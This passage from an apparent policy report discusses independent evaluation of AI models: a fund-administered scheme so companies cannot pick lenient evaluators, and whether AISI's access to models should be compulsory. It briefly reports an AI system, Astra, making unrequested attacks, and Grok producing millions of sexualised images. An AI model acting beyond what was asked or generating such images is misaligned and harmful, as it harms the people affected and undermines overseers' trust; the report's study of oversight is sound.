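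In their framework, Adan and colleagues define independence as freedom from undue influence by developers and by whoever supplies the infrastructure. This definition leaves out the pressure on AISI in September, which came from a foreign government that was neither a developer nor an infrastructure supplier. It also leaves out influence from a tester's own government, which in CAISI's case has an interest in the results.

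### Separating who pays from who evaluates

Kalkar and colleagues focus on the financial incentive for evaluators to be lenient, since a company that chooses and pays its evaluator is more likely to rehire a lenient one. They point to the 2008 financial crisis as a warning. Banks had paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another.

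Letting companies shop around for evaluators can distort results even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose each evaluator has a 30% chance of passing a borderline model. A company that hires five independent evaluators and publishes only the best result has an 83% chance of a pass (1 − 0.7⁵), compared with 30% if it has to accept one assigned evaluator.

Kalkar and colleagues propose taking the choice of evaluator away from companies. An oversight body would decide which organizations qualify as evaluators but would not test models itself. A separately governed fund administrator would collect compulsory fees from the companies on a sliding scale, then select and pay the evaluators. Neither companies nor evaluators would have a say in running the fund.

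For each job, evaluators would bid by submitting a plan that states the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence they need. The administrator would check that each plan was technically adequate before comparing prices. If several evaluators qualified, it would rotate the work or hold a competition. A company could object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but it could not pick a replacement. The administrator would pay in stages as the evaluator completed the work, whatever the findings.

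The fund would have five accounts. The first would pay for the evaluations, which are the scheme's main purpose. The second, which may do the most for independence, would be a protected reserve for repeating tests, checking corrections and responding to incidents. Neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto its use. The other three would support shared methods and new evaluators, public reporting, and administration.

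The plan would also have an arbitration authority make a binding decision if a company refused to hand over information. If information were still missing, the evaluator could report that the evidence was insufficient, so a company could not pass by withholding it.

Publication is the weaker part of the scheme. The company and the oversight body would receive the full report, while the public would get a structured statement of what the evaluator tested, the overall result and its limits. This would be more useful than AISI's anonymised Trends Report because readers could tell which system it described, but they could not check the analysis behind it.

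Kalkar and colleagues cite the fees that drug companies have paid the FDA since 1992 as a precedent. Those fees fund the agency's review of trial results, but the companies still design and run most of the trials. The AI proposal goes further than American drug regulation because an AI company would lose control of the test as well as the review.

Several of the institutions do not exist yet, as the paper acknowledges, and there are no agreed standards for judging an evaluator's competence or methods. All four authors belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so the plan would expand their own field. Government control could also return through the oversight body. The federal proposals would have the Commerce Department, or CAISI within it, license evaluators, and the department restricted Anthropic's models in June. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that insulating the oversight body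 from political change may be wise.

### Goodwill or legal compulsion

Voluntary access has let AISI test several leading models before release, sometimes with their safeguards off, and find dozens of vulnerabilities, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Companies cooperate partly because AISI does not punish them for what it finds. If a bad result could lead to a fine, a company's lawyers would have reason to limit what its staff told the testers. A law requiring this cooperation would also have to specify the access and tests in advance, while the methods are still changing.

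British law also could not easily force an American company to hand over a model the company had not yet released in Britain, and it would not have removed the pressure from the White House in September. A company facing conflicting demands from the two governments might delay its British launch.

One argument for making companies submit their models for testing is that a voluntary system lets them submit the models they expect to do well and hold back the others. Drug companies similarly left unfavourable trials unpublished. Such selection is hard to detect because the British government does not say which models it tests. Testers that depend on companies for access may also soften their conclusions, because a harsh report could lose them access to the next model. AISI has shown no clear sign of this, and its finding about Astra's unrequested attacks contradicted one of OpenAI's claims,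 but OpenAI remained free to refuse the next test.

Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, raised another weakness in the House of Commons in May, saying that AISI's work before release had not prevented xAI's chatbot, Grok, from producing more than 3 million sexualised images (Westminster Brief). Her point supports a power to block releases or order corrections, which goes beyond a right to test. If Parliament granted only the right to test, AISI would still be a source of evidence for others to act on, as it is now.

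On balance, the September dispute strengthens the case for a legal minimum for access. Access that took years to build lapsed after an informal request, and the British government had to lobby to get it back. A law could require any developer selling a model in Britain to let AISI test it, including a version without safeguards. It could also let AISI name companies that refuse. Voluntary agreements could still provide earlier and deeper access.

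Such a law would secure tests when a model is released, but not before, as long as Washington could tell American companies to wait. To secure earlier tests, Britain would need an agreement with the United States government. Researchers at the University of Surrey recommend that countries negotiate such guarantees between governments instead of relying on contracts with companies.
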